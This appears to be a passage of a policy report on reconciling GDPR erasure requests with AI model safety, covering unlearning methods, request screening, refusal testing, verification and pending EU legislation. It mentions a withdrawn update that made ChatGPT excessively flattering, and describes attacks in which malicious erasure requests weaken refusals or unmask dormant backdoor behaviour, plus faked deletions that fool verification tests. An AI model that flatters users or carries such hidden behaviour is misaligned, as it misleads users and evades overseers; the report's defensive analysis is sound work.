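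Wrongly refusing a request can be expensive, because the court held in *Brillen Rottler* that people can claim compensation when a controller fails to respect their rights, even if it did not misuse their data. They must prove actual damage, and they cannot recover it if their own conduct was the main cause. A&O Shearman therefore advises most controllers to grant a suspicious access request first and raise the question of abuse if a dispute follows. That is bad advice for a request to change a model's weights, because the change may be what the attacker wants. It would be safer to delete the data from the training set and block it in the model's answers while the investigation continues. Faegre Drinker notes that the Commission has proposed making abuse easier to prove, at least for access requests, but the proposal is not yet law.

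### Does the data look harmful to the model?

A provider could also screen the submitted data. Software might flag text with an unusual number of common words such as "please", pictures with faint added patterns, or groups of near-identical records. The GDPR does not allow a provider to refuse erasure because the data looks suspicious, so a flag can only prompt a closer review, which might turn up evidence of abuse under Article 12(5).

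Even an accurate screen would mostly flag honest people, because malicious requests are likely to be rare. As an invented example, suppose that a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them malicious, and that its screen catches 92.7% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The screen would flag about 93 malicious requests and 9,999 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
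|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Lawful | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,092 | 989,908 | 1,000,000 |

The probability that a flagged request is malicious is

93 / (93 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

If the provider refused every flagged request, it would wrongly turn away more than a hundred people for each attacker it stopped. It would also miss seven attackers, and a single request was enough to do serious damage in some experiments.

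The provider therefore has to review the flagged requests within the usual one-month deadline. If the million requests arrive evenly over a year, about 840 flagged ones arrive each month. At an hour each, six full-time reviewers could handle them. But an hour may be enough only to rule out an obvious mistake. Collecting the kind of evidence the Arnsberg court wanted might take a full day per request, which would require about 42 reviewers. If all the requests arrived in one month, perhaps after a news story about the company, the provider would need about 500.

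To use the two-month extension, the provider must tell the person about the delay within the first month. A flag does not by itself make a request complex enough to qualify. If the provider refuses, it must explain why and tell the person how to complain or go to court. If the reviewer has found nothing by the deadline, the provider has no legal basis for refusing.

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more attackers. Catching all 100 attackers would raise the malicious share of flagged requests only from 0.92% to 0.99%. For that share to reach half, the screen would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,800 lawful requests.

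A second screen could get close to this if its mistakes were independent of the first screen's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 86 malicious requests and 100 lawful ones. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because an honest request that sets off one screen may well set off another. For example, a blogger who writes very politely might set off any screen that checks for common words.

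The burden is much lighter for a small provider. A company with 1,000 requests a year would wrongly flag about ten, and one person could examine each properly. That company might never receive a malicious request, so it would have little chance to find out whether its screen worked.

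## How can a provider delete data and keep its safeguards intact?

The safest way to carry out a valid request is to block the data in the model's answers at once, delete it from the training files, and train the next model without it. This doesn't change the live model's weights, so its trained refusals stay intact, but the data remains in those weights until a new model replaces them. A provider that edits the live weights instead should choose the forget set itself, test refusals before release, and be able to undo the change. Researchers have published several defences against harmful unlearning, but their results mostly concern accuracy rather than refusals.

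### Four ways to carry out a request

| Method | What it removes | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the source data and wait for the next training run | The data from the files now, and its influence from the next model | Weeks or months for a large model | The current model keeps the data |
| Filter the outputs | Nothing, but it keeps the data out of answers | As soon as the provider updates the filter | Users get around it, or it blocks other people with the same name |
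| Retrain one component | The data's influence on that component | Depends on the component's size | The data may also have influenced the rest of the model |
| Edit the live weights | Some or most of the data's influence | Usually the fastest way to change the weights | Weaker refusals and other damage |

Retraining one component suits a company that adapts someone else's model by training it on customer records. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes designs that confine this training to small added modules called adapters. If customer records influenced only the adapter, the company can retrain it and leave the main model alone. The company should still test the adapter and model together, because an adapter can change whether the model refuses requests.

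*Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) describes a design that keeps information about identities in an external memory, from which the provider can delete one person's entries. The provider then readapts the model's weights, so the design still carries the risks of editing them. It also does not formally guarantee that all the information is gone.

Editing the weights is fast, but the resulting model's accuracy depends heavily on the settings. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak removed randomly chosen images from a CIFAR-10 classifier. Retraining took 1,539 seconds. Another method took 111 seconds to estimate the removed images' effect on the weights and subtract it. This left the model 94.0% accurate, but with other settings accuracy fell as low as 16%. A third method, which adds noise to the weights,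 reduced accuracy to chance when 5% of the images were removed. Retraining lost almost no accuracy even when 30% were removed.

Speed matters to the person making the request. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) argues that the benefit of unlearning may shrink with every hour of delay, especially where privacy or safety is at stake. For Clara Weiss, the retired nurse, an output filter could stop the chatbot from repeating her illness long before anyone had finished testing an edited model. Parts of this approach are documented practice. OpenAI has filtered a few people's names, and Anthropic leaves deleted chats out of future training.

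### Taking the forget set out of the requester's hands

A provider that has its own copy of the data can unlearn that instead of the requester's files. If it has no copy, it could use MAGE, a method that *From Anchors to Supervision* introduced in April 2026. It is "corpus-free", meaning that it needs neither the requester's documents nor the original training data. The requester supplies a name, with a short description if the name is ambiguous, and the model itself supplies the rest:

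1. The provider asks the model for short statements about the person, ten times over. It scores each detail, such as a place or a book title, by the share of answers that mention it. In the tests on famous people, it kept details with a score of at least 0.2.
2. It asks how each of these details relates to the person and keeps any new ones that recur. This produces a network of linked details.
3. It follows random paths through the network, favouring strong links, and turns pairs of linked details into questions whose answer is the person's name. These questions are the forget set.
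4. It writes similar questions about neighbouring subjects, which it can use to preserve what the model knows about them.
5. It runs an ordinary unlearning method on the result.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7b-chat, averaged over eight famous people in the RWKU benchmark. The comparison method, ELUDe, builds its questions from Wikipedia with the help of another AI model. Only the gradient ascent rows include data to preserve.

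| Unlearning method and source of questions | Knowledge of the person (lower is better) | Knowledge of neighbouring subjects (higher is better) | General trivia (higher is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| NPO, MAGE | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| NPO, ELUDe | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss, MAGE | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
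| Gradient ascent with retain loss, ELUDe | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

MAGE needed no outside material and made the model forget slightly more than ELUDe did, but the side effects were severe. With NPO, the score for general trivia fell by 59%, while the score for the person the model was supposed to forget fell by 51%. The MMLU score barely moved, so a provider that relied on it would have missed the damage.

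The method may also miss facts. For one invented author in the TOFU benchmark, it recovered six of eight groups of facts but missed the author's gender and parents' jobs. If the chatbot mentions Weiss's illness only when someone gives the title of her blog, ten general questions about her might not reveal it.

If requesters supply only a name, they can't hide a "please" in the text, but a false name could still do harm. An impostor could submit a journalist's name without needing any of the journalist's writing. A misleading description could direct the process to the wrong person with that name. A saboteur could also choose names that overlap with another subject inside the model, as in Li and colleagues' attack. They might even publish many pages linking their own name to that subject, so that the model recalls the two together and the subject ends up in the forget set. This last possibility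 is an inference, and *From Anchors to Supervision* did not test false identifiers.

Checking whether the generated questions concern only the requester would be more useful than checking them for factual errors. When the researchers varied the share of correct questions from 0% to 100%, the results hardly changed, possibly because every answer is the person's name, so even a false question teaches the model to avoid that name.

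### Repairing or preventing damage

Jasiorski and colleagues propose a repair they call "healing". The provider holds back some data when it first trains the model. After unlearning an item, it briefly trains the model on the remaining data and on "twins", the reserved items most similar to the one it removed. In Weiss's case, a twin might be another patient's blog.

They tested this by unlearning 25 images from each classifier. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. The figures are the best results among several versions of the repair that used the remaining data, with or without twins.

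| Test | Accuracy before | After unlearning | After one pass of repair | After longer repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise added to the weights | 91.5% | 66.8% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, estimated effect subtracted | 91.5% | 80.3% | 91.0% | 91.2% |
| MNIST, more damaging images, estimated effect subtracted | 99.0% | 11.7% | 74.7% | 87.7% |

The twins may contribute little. Across the three datasets and two unlearning methods in the main experiment, training on the remaining data alone gave the best final result in two of six cases and did well in the others. In the MNIST test with more damaging images, randomly chosen substitutes eventually reached 92.7%, better than the twins. The reserve also took up 30% of the training data, and holding it back lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 95.3% to 91.5%.

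Jasiorski and colleagues describe healing as a step towards reversing the changes that unlearning made, so it also works against erasure to some extent. A provider would have to make sure that the twin was not a near-copy of the deleted data, such as an article quoting Weiss's blog at length.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* describes a method meant to keep unlearning from damaging language models. The method adds small random noise during unlearning to the model's internal representation of the data it should keep. This makes the model less sensitive to words from the forget set that appear later in unrelated questions.

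To measure this, the researchers took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in their forget set. This alone cut accuracy by an average of 23.3% for one family of unlearning methods and 43.3% for another, which included NPO. The noise restored 66.3% and 51.7% of the lost accuracy respectively, though individual methods ranged from 18.5% to 91.4%. The test simulates an accident rather than a deliberate attack. For deliberate attacks that use common words, the most relevant defence is the remedy Ren and colleagues proposed, which made models more resistant to that kind of attack in their experiments.

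None of these defences deals with dormant behaviour that appears when a provider deletes the records masking it. A provider could remove everything the requester contributed, not just the records they named. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment on image classifiers, this would have removed the harmful images along with the masking ones. This idea is untested, and an attacker could get around it by using two accounts.

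### A safe release procedure

No provider is known to have published a procedure for releasing a model after unlearning. The steps below combine laboratory findings with practices from other kinds of model updates.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Process requests in batches | The CNIL recommends this for retraining; for unlearning it is a proposal |
| Limit how far the weights may move | Laboratory method |
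| Test refusals and general ability before and after | Familiar from ordinary model releases; a proposal for erasure |
| Release to a small share of users first | Common in software; a proposal for erasure |
| Keep a way back to the old weights | OpenAI has reversed an ordinary update; a proposal for erasure |

Batching deletion requests reduces the number of edits and also helps protect privacy. Liu and colleagues explain that someone who makes a series of deletion requests can learn from the model's responses whether particular data was in the training set. If the provider releases one new version a month, that person has fewer versions to compare.

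A provider can limit how much deletion changes the model by penalising it for drifting from its original predictions, or by stopping once it has forgotten enough. *SAUL* (2026) takes the second approach, removing the pressure to forget when the model meets a set criterion. If the criterion is too strict, the method may still remove related knowledge. Even a small change can be unsafe, since a single update was enough to ruin the classifiers in Huang and colleagues' attack.

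#### Testing refusals

The refusal test needs enough harmful instructions to detect a modest change. Song and colleagues' 300 were plenty for the large rise they found. Suppose instead that the true rate of harmful answers rises only from 7.3%, the starting figure in their test, to 10%. If the provider tests each version on n separate instructions, the typical random error in the measured difference is

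√(0.073 × 0.927 / n + 0.10 × 0.90 / n)

With 300 instructions this is about 2.3 percentage points, almost as large as the 2.7-point rise itself. With 3,000 it is about 0.7 points, and the rise would stand out. (Using the same instructions for both versions usually makes the comparison more sensitive.)

The provider should compare each edited model with the last fully trained one, not just with the previous month's version. Otherwise it could accept a one-point loss every month and lose twelve points in a year. It should also repeat some tests with words from the forget set added to the questions, because the common-word attack doesn't lower scores on the ordinary versions.

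A staged release can reveal problems that the tests missed. The provider can monitor it with a separate classifier that flags harmful answers, because editing the main model does not change the classifier. If the classifier flags more answers from the new version than from the old one on similar traffic, the provider has reason to stop the release. This comparison will not reliably expose a dormant behaviour whose trigger only the attacker knows.

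In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said that it had not specifically tested for this before release. The update was unrelated to erasure, but the case shows that a provider can reverse a change to a model that millions of people use, and may need to if its tests miss a problem.

### When going back restores erased data

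If a provider restores a model's old weights, it also restores the data it had since unlearned. Suppose it unlearns 200 people's data in one batch and discovers two weeks later that one request was malicious. Keeping the damaged model harms its users, but restoring the old weights puts the other 199 people's data back in the model.

The provider can reduce this conflict by filtering all 200 people's details from the day it accepts their requests, and keeping the filter on after it releases the edited model. If it has to go back to the old weights, the filter is already working. It can then repeat the unlearning on those weights for the 199 honest requests, test the result and release it. This follows the EDPB's approach to back-ups.

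The old weights may contain personal data, so the provider should keep them offline, restrict access and set a date for deleting them. The GDPR sets no specific retention period. Storing only the difference between the old and new weights would not solve the problem, because anyone who also has the new weights could use the difference to recover the old ones.

*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) proposes retraining from a saved model that is safer to keep because it never learned from the raw records. The provider trains this model on a privacy-protected version of its data and saves a copy, then trains it further on the original data to recover the lost accuracy. When deletion requests arrive, the provider goes back to the saved copy and repeats the second stage without the forget set. Errors do not build up because every round starts from that same copy. However, the provider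 has to plan for this before training, and more accuracy requires more retraining each time. Dormant behaviour could still appear if the second stage included the harmful records without the ones that masked them.

### How can anyone tell that the data is gone?

Xue and colleagues divide verification methods into behavioural ones, which examine a model's responses, and parametric ones, which examine its weights or quantities calculated from them. A model can pass one check and fail another, so a provider could publish only the favourable result. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that unlearning has no standard evaluation method.

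Tests of a model's outputs can wrongly suggest that information is gone, even when nobody intends to deceive. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found that existing methods stop language models from stating information but leave it in their internal representations. It proposes training the model against a probe, a tool that tries to read the information from those representations. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* also describes how enough internal structure can survive for an attacker to recover supposedly forgotten information.

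A dishonest provider can also fake a deletion. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (November 2026), by Zhou, Zhu and Liu, describes two ways to do this for image classifiers. To fake the removal of a whole category, they changed only the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into an answer. To fake the removal of individual images, they left the model unchanged, intercepted any query containing one of those images, and returned the response for a similar image outside the training set. The fakes passed three output-based tests 97.0% of the time for categories and 97.7% for individual images.

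The interception is effectively a secret output filter. A provider can honestly tell Weiss that it has filtered her details, but it is dishonest if it uses the filter to claim that it has changed the weights.

Zhou and colleagues propose comparing what happens inside the old and new models when they process the same deleted images. Their method, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), measures four things:

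- whether different parts of the network respond strongly
- how far the image's internal representation has moved
- whether the image still has the same nearest neighbours
- how well it still fits among comparable images

RUV makes the same measurements on similar images that the model was supposed to keep, which helps rule out a general change in the model. It then shuffles the labels "deleted" and "kept" many times to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance. It accepts that unlearning took place only if at least two of the four measures show a larger difference.

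RUV accepted genuine unlearning 98.9% of the time for whole categories and 94.9% for individual images, and it rejected more than 99% of fakes. It was worse at detecting incomplete unlearning. When the researchers removed only three quarters of the requested data, RUV still accepted the result 84% of the time for categories and 65% for individual images.

These figures may not carry over to chatbots. Zhou and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and their main requests for individual images covered 10% of the training set. Weiss's forty posts would be a tiny fraction of a chatbot's training set. An auditor would also need assurance that the model being examined was the one the public uses. RUV checks forgetting and not safety, so it could approve a malicious request that the provider had carried out faithfully.

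RUV requires the old model and the deleted data, both of which the provider is supposed to get rid of. An audit would therefore have to take place during the short period when the provider keeps the old weights in case it needs to restore them. The provider would also have to isolate the deleted data until the audit was finished.

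## How could regulators protect both erasure rights and safety?

Regulators could let a provider respond to an erasure request by immediately filtering the data from its model's outputs, as long as the provider also leaves the data out of its next model by a fixed date and tests any model whose weights it edits. EU law already allows much of this. The EU's AI safety rules might catch some of the damage from a malicious request, but they do not mention erasure. Pending amendments to the GDPR would only partly settle what a provider may refuse.

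### What the AI Act already requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must also protect these systems against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how they behave. The article mentions data poisoning, which means tampering with training data. It does not mention malicious erasure requests, but having data removed to damage a system is arguably also tampering with its training data.

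Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems, but the largest models behind them fall under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by simulating attacks. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

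EU legislators amended the Act on 8 July 2026, with effect from 27 July, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to the dates given in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026).

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
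| Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must update their safety report on a model if a change materially undermines their reasons for considering its risks acceptable. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. An unlearning edit that weakened refusals could require an updated report, but the provider would first have to notice the weakening.

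Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale and a new one after a "substantial modification". This includes a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. A provider that described its unlearning procedure in the original assessment, with limits on how far accuracy may fall, could probably handle routine erasure requests without a new assessment.

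None of these texts covers changes made to satisfy an erasure request. A provider can't simply cite the AI Act to refuse one, because its Article 2 leaves the GDPR unaffected. The GDPR lets a controller keep data that a legal obligation requires it to process, but the provider would have to show that it could not meet its accuracy duty without the requester's records. That argument would fail for Clara Weiss's forty blog posts in a dataset drawn from much of the web. A company that trained a diagnostic tool on a few hundred patients with a rare disease might have a better case.

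### The pending GDPR amendments

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The table combines Barczentewicz's account of the proposal with a summary of the Council's position from *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German website about AI.

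| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | Legitimate interest as a legal basis, with an unconditional right to object | Legitimate interest as a legal basis, with the existing right to object |
| Sensitive data left in training sets or models | An exemption from the general ban | A narrow exemption: erase the data, or keep it out of outputs if erasure is technically impossible |
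| Abusive requests | Easier refusal of access requests | Easier refusal of unfounded or excessive access requests |
| Definition of personal data | Depends on whether the organisation holding the data can identify the person | Unchanged, but pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone |

The rule on AI training would make it harder to argue that a provider trained its model unlawfully. Providers already rely on legitimate interest, which KIberblick notes has been legally contested, and the new article would write this legal basis into law. Providers would still have to weigh their interest against those of the people affected, but fewer people could demand erasure because of unlawful processing, the ground that best supports compulsory retraining.

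Barczentewicz describes the Commission's proposal as a bargain in which developers would get a clearer legal basis and everyone else would get an unconditional right to object. A Council draft from May removed both from the binding text. The October position restores the clearer legal basis but not the unconditional right. This omission weakens privacy but has one advantage for safety, because a saboteur could also use an unconditional right, and the provider could not refuse by citing overriding reasons to continue processing the data.

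#### Sensitive data that remains in a model

The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would let a provider leave sensitive data unerased under certain conditions. The provider must have tried to avoid collecting such data and must erase any it finds. If erasure is impossible or would take "manifestly disproportionate effort", notably because it would mean re-engineering the model, the provider must instead keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. It must also document its reasoning and monitor whether the protection works. The exemption would not cover sensitive data that users type into a chatbot.

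If the final law follows this draft, a provider could have clear grounds to filter the details of Weiss's illness instead of changing the weights. But the draft does not define "re-engineering". Fully retraining a large model should qualify, but approximate unlearning costs far less, so a regulator might conclude that erasure is feasible and expect the provider to edit the live model. The law would then push providers towards the method most exposed to sabotage. Legislators could prevent this by stating that a provider need not use a method that would weaken the model's safeguards.

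Oddly, the exemption would also let a provider claim disproportionate effort over sensitive data, such as someone's medical history, but include no equivalent clause for ordinary data, such as their posts about gardening.

#### Does the abuse rule cover erasure?

The published accounts do not settle this, but they suggest that the rule is mainly about access. KIberblick describes the October version as a change to the right of access and adds that the Council's press release does not specify its scope. *Assessment of the first draft*, by the digital rights network EDRi, treats the rule in an earlier Council text as a limit on access, but warns that the change affects how people exercise all their rights under Articles 15 to 22, including erasure.

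If the rule covers only access, a provider that receives a malicious erasure request would still have to rely on the existing words "manifestly unfounded or excessive", as the Court of Justice interpreted them in *Brillen Rottler*. A requester's lawyer might even argue that legislators meant to leave erasure out because they wrote a special abuse rule only for access. Legislators could settle the question either way by adding a sentence to the final text.

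#### Where the negotiations stand

None of this is law yet. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council can start negotiating only once the European Parliament has adopted a position, and that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027. A joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

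### The arguments for and against looser rules

noyb, the Vienna privacy group, objects most strongly to the article on AI training. In noyb's *AI* (2026), it calls the change "digital expropriation". Its best argument is that the article would cover people who have never used an AI company's products, including things they wrote decades ago for quite different purposes. noyb also points out that the safeguards the Council mentions would apply anyway. Its claim that AI processing would "automatically" be lawful is harder to square with KIberblick's account, in which the balancing test remains. noyb also counts Germany among the supporters of the Council's position, whereas Rudl reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia.

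EDRi wants legislators to leave the rule on abusive requests as it is. People usually do not know what data a company holds about them, so an honest first request may have to be broad or exploratory. If the rule does change, EDRi wants the law to say that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory, and to require companies to document and explain each refusal. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. A rule against requests with an ulterior purpose could block requests from these drivers as well as from saboteurs.

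The data protection authorities focused on the definition of personal data. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, warning that the Commission's version "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Every GDPR right depends on that definition. If a provider could say that it has no realistic way to identify the people in its training data, it might have no duty to erase their data. The Council kept the definition, but its rule on pseudonymised data could still remove that duty for a company that buys training data with the names replaced by codes.

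Barczentewicz makes the case for looser rules, drawing on comments from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre. Anyone who trains a model on a large part of the web will collect some sensitive data by accident, so a strict ban forbids something developers cannot avoid. Barczentewicz writes that a clear exemption with duties attached "answers a question that legislators can no longer sidestep", and also thinks that leaving such questions to regulators' guidance gives too much power to bodies that have interpreted the GDPR very broadly. The argument is convincing for accidental collection, but it doesn't justify letting a provider keep the data after the person objects.

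These disagreements are mostly about when a company may use personal data and when people can challenge that use, and have little to do with how to change a trained model safely. Someone could agree with noyb on AI training and still want providers to use filters and scheduled retraining.

### When a regulator orders a model deleted

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to delete models built with improperly obtained or retained data, not just individual records. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement.

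In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. It also used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it developed from users' photos. Because the company agreed to these terms, no court ruled in this case on how far the FTC's power extends.

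Deleting the whole model is safer in one respect than unlearning particular data, because it does not leave a hastily edited model in service. But people who depend on the model lose it, and if the model is a classifier that detects misuse, deleting it removes a safeguard.

Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue in *Forget Me Not?* that US regulators should match the remedy to the harm, from targeted unlearning to deletion of the whole model. That scale makes sense for privacy but could mislead regulators about safety, because the seemingly milder remedy of targeted unlearning can weaken a model's refusals while leaving the model available to the public. Regulators who order targeted unlearning should therefore also require a test of the edited model's refusals.

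### Five options for regulators

| Option | Who gains most | How someone could abuse it | Does EU law allow it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept output filters as compliance | Providers, and people who need a quick remedy | A provider relies on the filter forever and never removes the data | In some cases |
| Allow scheduled batches | Providers and users of the model | A provider keeps postponing the next batch | Yes, within the GDPR's time limits |
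| Require safety tests after each change | Users of the model | A provider designs a test that every deletion fails | Testing is allowed, but no rule requires it specifically for erasure |
| Create a narrow safety exception | Providers that receive a harmful request | A provider calls any inconvenient request dangerous | No, it would need new legislation |
| Require independent audits | Requesters, who cannot check for themselves | A provider shows the auditor a different model | Regulators may audit, but providers have no routine duty to commission one |

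#### Output filters and scheduled batches

A filter and a removal schedule work best together, because the filter acts at once and the schedule sets a date for removing the data from the model. Hutson and colleagues likewise recommend using exact or certified unlearning for requests with legal force and lighter filters for everyday use.

France's CNIL already accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate, but a regulator could limit how long a filter is accepted. For example, a filter might count as compliance until the provider releases its next fully trained model, or for twelve months, whichever comes first. The provider would then have to show that the data is gone or justify an extension. Filters should not count as compliance for models with published weights, because people can run those models without the filter.

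The GDPR's time limits make it hard to rely on batches without a filter. If a provider starts a batch every two months and needs three weeks to process and test it, a request that just misses one batch would take almost three months. That barely meets the extended deadline, and not every request qualifies for the extension. A single malicious request could also make the edited model fail its tests, delaying the honest requests in the same batch.

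#### Safety tests

Testing a model takes fewer resources than training one. Putting 3,000 harmful instructions to the old and new versions produces only 6,000 answers to grade. The AI Act already requires providers of the largest models to evaluate them, so regulators could begin by stating that changes made for erasure must be evaluated like any other change. The burden would be heavier for a small company without its own safety team. A shared public test might help, although providers could tune their models to it.

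The rule must also say what happens when an edited model fails. If the provider could then refuse the erasure request, it would have a reason to choose a crude unlearning method. A better rule would bar the provider from releasing the edited model but still require it to erase the data. The provider would keep the filter running while it tried another method or retrained the model.

#### A narrow safety exception

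The GDPR has no security exception like California's, but Article 23 allows the EU or a member state to restrict people's rights by law for purposes such as public security and the protection of others. Providers cannot create these restrictions themselves, and any restriction must be necessary and proportionate and respect the essence of the right.

The exception could be narrow because a provider rarely needs to keep the data permanently. If an attacker asks for the deletion of records that mask a dormant behaviour, the provider needs time to find and remove the harmful records too, after which it can grant the request. The exception could therefore permit only a delay in changing the weights. It would not let the provider show the person's data in answers or use it to train new models, and it would expire unless a regulator renewed it. The provider would have to support its safety claim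 by giving the regulator its test results.

Records of abuse need a separate rule from models, since a provider may have to keep the records for as long as a user is banned. A single deadline for both would either give providers too much time to change their models or force them to delete the records too early.

#### Independent audits

Data protection authorities can already carry out audits and demand access to the data they need under Article 58 of the GDPR. Auditors would not have to examine every request. If a provider falsely claims to have carried out 5% of its deletions, the probability that a random sample of 60 includes at least one false claim is

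1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

To be as likely to catch a provider that fakes only 1%, the auditor would need a sample of about 300. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises every fake, which the available tests cannot guarantee for language models.

The auditor should test refusals as well as deletion, on the version of the model that the public uses. A provider that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. A regulator could instead assign auditors at random and charge the provider a fixed fee, though it would first have to find enough qualified people.
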